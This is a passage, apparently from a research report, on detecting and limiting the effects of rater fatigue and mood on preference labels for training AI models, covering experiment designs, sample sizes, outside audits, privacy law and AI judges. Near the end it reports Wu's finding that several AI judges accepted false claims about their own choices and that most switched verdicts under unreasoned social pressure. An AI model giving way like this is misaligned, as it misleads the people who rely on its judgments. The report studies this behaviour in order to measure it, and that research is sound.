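The same approach could separate partisanship from post-election anger if the same raters worked before and after the election. The approach fails if every rater is under the same strain throughout the project, because there are no ordinary sessions to compare against. The pull toward comforting answers then becomes part of r_A and r_B, the scores the developer uses to train the model for everyone.

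## How can a feedback programme detect and limit these effects?

A developer can test whether fatigue or mood shifts its preference labels by building a small experiment into ordinary labelling work, though nobody appears to have published one. Outsiders can only look for signs of these effects in a finished model's answers, and those signs have several possible causes. There is little evidence that the usual remedies, such as breaks and session limits, work. Using AI judges instead of human raters avoids fatigue but introduces other biases.

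### A study inside ordinary work

The developer would mix test pairs into raters' normal queue. In most of these pairs, the two answers would be similar in quality but one would be warmer. The developer would shuffle which answer comes first and randomly assign each pair to raters and to the first or last hour of a shift. Without random assignment, tired raters might happen to get the harder prompts.

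Raters would also judge some pairs again a couple of weeks later, without being told that these are repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeating everything would be expensive, but argue that even a small set of repeats is informative, though they don't say how small it can be. They also suggest rewording some items and changing the order of others, to check whether raters are reacting to the wording or the layout.

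After each block of work, raters could answer two optional questions about their mood and tiredness. The platform would log working hours, breaks and previous tasks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest estimating a rater's recent exposure to distressing material from the share of sensitive prompts in their latest work. They would also check whether labels shifted when the instructions, the model or the vendor's policies changed, since such shifts could be mistaken for effects of strain.

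The developer could then fit a regression:

log-odds of choosing the warmer answer = item + rater + c × state

The item and rater terms account for the pair being judged and each rater's lasting preference for warmer answers. The state is 0 in the first hour of a shift and 1 in the last. If c is 0.12, a rater who chooses the warmer answer 50% of the time in the first hour will choose it 53% of the time in the last.

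Because the developer assigned the hour at random, c shows the effect of working late in a shift. The same regression with reported mood is harder to interpret because mood was not randomly assigned.

### How many labels would it take?

For independent labels in two separate groups, the usual formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

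The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a shift from 50% to 53%, n is about 4,350.

Labels from the same rater aren't independent, because someone who likes warm answers will keep choosing them. If each rater gives 50 labels with a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Each group then needs about 15,000 labels from 300 raters.

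A developer needs far less data to detect the effect of tiredness by comparing each rater's scores when she is fresh and when she is tired than by comparing different raters. If she likes warm responses, that preference raises both totals equally, so it cancels out when the developer subtracts one total from the other.

| Design | Labels in each condition | Raters in total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, 1 label per rater | 4,350 | 8,700 |
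| Separate groups, 50 labels per rater | 15,000 | 600 |
| Same raters fresh and tired, 25 labels each time | 4,130 | 165 |
| As above, but fatigue affects some raters more than others | 6,300 | 250 |
| Same raters judge the same 25 pairs fresh and tired | 2,270 | 90 |

The fourth row assumes that the effect of fatigue varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The last row assumes that raters change 26% of their labels between the two occasions, as crowd workers did on other labelling tasks. Out of 1,000 repeated pairs, 260 labels would change, and a 3-point shift would mean 145 of them changed toward the warmer answer and 115 away from it. Repeating pairs saves nothing if raters choose at random both times, because half the labels would then change. Half the raters should label the pairs first when fresh and the other half first when tired, in case they remember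 their earlier choices.

A company with tens of thousands of raters could probably collect any of these samples within days. Even finding no effect would be useful, because an estimate of zero from 165 raters would rule out a shift of much more than 2 points in either direction, as long as fatigue affects raters similarly.

### Warning signs in existing data

Some checks need only the timestamps and labels that many platforms already store. In the Setswana tweet project, overall agreement was 0.76, excellent by a common convention, but it fell from 0.82 to 0.64 between the fourth and fifth main batches. Calculating agreement for each batch would have shown the fall. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having annotators label each batch within a short period and checking for long runs of the same label.

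Collecting preference labels over a short period could backfire, since raters who all work on the same afternoon may agree more only because they are equally tired.

Checking the reward model is harder because ordinary accuracy barely changes when some labels are wrong. Wu found that statistical tests could detect when as few as 10% of labels had been swapped, but the tests require training several models or having a reference model trained on clean labels. Labels from the first hour of each shift could serve as a rough substitute for clean labels.

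A faulty reward model can appear to work well when there is no reference model to compare it with. Wu used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. With half the training labels swapped, the picks scored no better than random ones on a reward model trained on the original labels. The faulty model's own scores for its picks still rose as the number of answers increased.

### Auditing a model from outside

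Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for people who have no access to the raters. They make five predictions based on their hypothesis that strain makes raters prefer answers that validate the user's feelings.

| Prediction | What a test needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Raters prefer validating answers more the longer their exposure to distressing content | Private records on individual raters |
| 2. The validating style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones | Answers from public models |
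| 3. Models trained by different raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Answers, plus knowledge of raters' conditions |
| 4. Affected models validate more, relative to redirecting users to advice or help, when users are distressed | Answers, plus knowledge of raters' conditions |
| 5. Affected models offer support instead of a stock refusal on borderline prompts, such as those expressing suicidal thoughts | Answers, plus knowledge of raters' conditions |

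They describe only the first as impossible to test from outside. But the last three compare models whose raters are known to have differed or worked under different conditions, and developers rarely disclose those differences.

The audit uses 200 prompts, with 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software classifies each sentence as validating the user's feelings, asking a question or redirecting the user to advice or help. One measure is (V + 1)/(R + 1), where V is the number of validating sentences and R is the number of redirecting ones. An answer with five validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 3, and an answer with two of each scores 1.

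A planned first trial would use three versions of Tülu 3, an open model, saved after successive stages of training. It would test whether the measures are reliable, not whether strained raters affected the model. GPT-4o judged the new preference pairs used to train Tülu 3, so the trial could show a style passing from one model to another, but it couldn't reveal any human rater's mood.

Even a clear result on a commercial model would not identify the cause. If a chatbot comforts grieving users at length and answers tax questions plainly, strained raters could have produced this pattern, but so could a developer who wanted it, or well-rested raters who think grieving people need comfort. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their prediction with a model that is equally warm on every subject, which is a weak comparison because most people would want more sympathy after a bereavement than when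 asking about a spreadsheet. They accept that attributing the pattern to raters' states would require rater records or a controlled experiment.

### Breaks, rotation and clearer tasks

Some projects already limit working time. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a dataset of 3,000 Bengali memes, annotators worked in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes with compulsory breaks of 10 to 15 minutes. They labelled no more than about 40 to 50 memes a day, because in a trial period they had reported being less attentive after that many, especially when judging sarcasm and offensiveness. There was no comparison group without breaks, so it's unclear how much the limits helped. The daily cap can't be applied directly to preference ranking, since it allowed about eight minutes per meme. A vendor could learn more by randomly varying the length of breaks and comparing the labels.

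Moving raters away from disturbing material is worthwhile for their own sake, but it may not protect the labels if they carry the strain into preference ranking. A developer could leave a day or more between the two kinds of task and use the task logs to check whether the earlier work still affects raters' choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that better psychological support, fair pay and limits on exposure might improve the data as well as workers' lives, but no one has tested this on preference labels.

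The evidence for giving raters clear criteria is somewhat better. Mortágua cites several studies in which people did better on tasks with clearer instructions, though these findings were correlational. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before choosing, which might reduce the effect of mood on their choices, but did not test this. If the criteria are mistaken, making them clear can lead every rater to make the same error.

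Letting raters abstain may remove some labels that mean little. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when people can say they don't know. Mortágua cites research in which using information about annotators' confidence made combined labels more accurate, although unskilled annotators tend to be overconfident.

Letting raters abstain can create a new bias if some groups abstain more than others. Suppose 80 of 100 Democrats and 30 of 100 Republicans prefer answer A. If half the Republicans who prefer each answer abstain, A's share rises from 55% to 63% (95 of 150) without anyone changing their mind. Developers should record who abstains and on which pairs.

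### Matching work to mood

Mortágua's recommender system gives each item to the annotator likely to label it best at that moment. Mortágua tested it on groups of 30 simulated annotators with an average accuracy of about 75%. The simulation assumed that each point on a ten-point mood scale changed accuracy by 6%, and that each level of fatigue reduced it by 2% or 4%. Annotators reached the first level of fatigue after 50 labels and another level after every 20 more.

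Compared with choosing annotators by past accuracy alone, the system produced 37% more correct labels with the smaller fatigue effect and 42% more with the larger one. The accuracy of the models trained on those labels improved by only 2.5% and 3.7%.

These gains arose partly because the recommender had access to the rules that the simulated annotators followed. The comparison system was also easy to beat because it chose annotators only by past accuracy. Such a system tends to keep choosing the same few people, and a simulated annotator would lose 16% or 32% after 200 labels in a row. Rotating annotators might have achieved much of the improvement without any data on mood, but Mortágua didn't test that.

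Another problem is that there is often no correct preference label. If a developer sent emotional prompts only to cheerful raters, the reward model would learn what cheerful people prefer, which might be no better than learning what tired people prefer.

### Privacy and honest answers

Tracking raters' moods may also be illegal. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, bans digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, or to infer their political opinions or health. The ban would seem to cover a system that assigned tasks by mood. It is less clear whether it covers a voluntary survey that researchers analyse separately.

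These EU data rules cover people without employment contracts, and they apply to platforms based anywhere if the work takes place in the EU. According to the directive's preamble, platforms for small online tasks such as tagging may be covered, but some data vendors may organise their work in ways that fall outside the directive. Enforcement may also be uneven at first. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that all the other member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law.

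Raters have good reason to worry about how a company will use their answers about mood and politics. Someone who reports distress might lose shifts, and someone who reports an unpopular political view might stop getting political prompts. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), an EU directive on gig work gives workers access to human review of significant automated decisions and lets them contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Even with these protections, raters may prefer to say they are fine.

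Raters who fear a penalty for being tired may say they are rested, which would also distort the data. Suppose half of all raters are tired, and fatigue shifts their choices by 6 points. If half of the tired raters say they are rested, a third of the "rested" group will be tired, and the measured difference between the groups will be 4 points instead of 6.

An independent research group could collect raters' answers and give the developer only overall results, leaving out small groups whose members might be identifiable. The vendor would never see individual answers, and raters would get the same pay whether or not they responded. If the developer only needs to know whether long shifts or disturbing tasks change labels, it can assign shift lengths and tasks at random and skip the questions about feelings.

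### Would AI judges solve the problem?

AI judges don't have bad moods, but some can be swayed by false claims about their own choices. Wu had 15 language models choose between answers in 200 pairs and explain their choices, then calmly told them they had chosen the other answer. Nine of the models almost always objected. The other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time.

Some models seem to have detected the mistake only by comparing it with their written explanation. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons, four of the 15 models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected the claim almost every time.

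Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told the models which answer they had chosen, but said the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time, although Wu gave no reasons. This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error affected the other two.

These results matter less when a judge gives one verdict that nobody challenges, as in most automated labelling, and more when the judge's instructions hint at the preferred answer. The models Wu tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also much less capable than the best current ones.

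AI judges can have political leanings too. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three AI judges on a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and a balanced one, on a scale where positive scores meant left-leaning. The average scores were 50 for the left-leaning answer, −62 for the right-leaning one and 16 for the balanced one. The researchers averaged the scores to reduce bias, but averaging can't remove a lean that all three judges share. Because the test included only one balanced answer, the score of 16 could also mean that the answer itself leaned slightly left.

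Developers can test for such leanings by hiding names or adding a judge from another model family. *Poli-Bias* (2026) did both when using Claude Opus 4.5 to assess answers about international conflicts. Hiding the countries' identities changed the scores only slightly, and a second judge, GLM-4.7, led to the same main conclusions. A developer could replace party names with "Party A" and "Party B", though many political answers would still be easy to link to a party.

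A single AI judge is in some ways like one very consistent rater, and collecting more of its labels won't remove its biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that a bias could pass from model to model with no human involved, making its origin harder to trace.

That consistency makes an AI judge useful for checking human labels. Suppose raters choose the warmer answer 50% of the time in the morning and 53% in the evening. If the same AI judge chooses it 52% of the time on both sets of pairs, the developer has more reason to suspect that the raters changed rather than the pairs.
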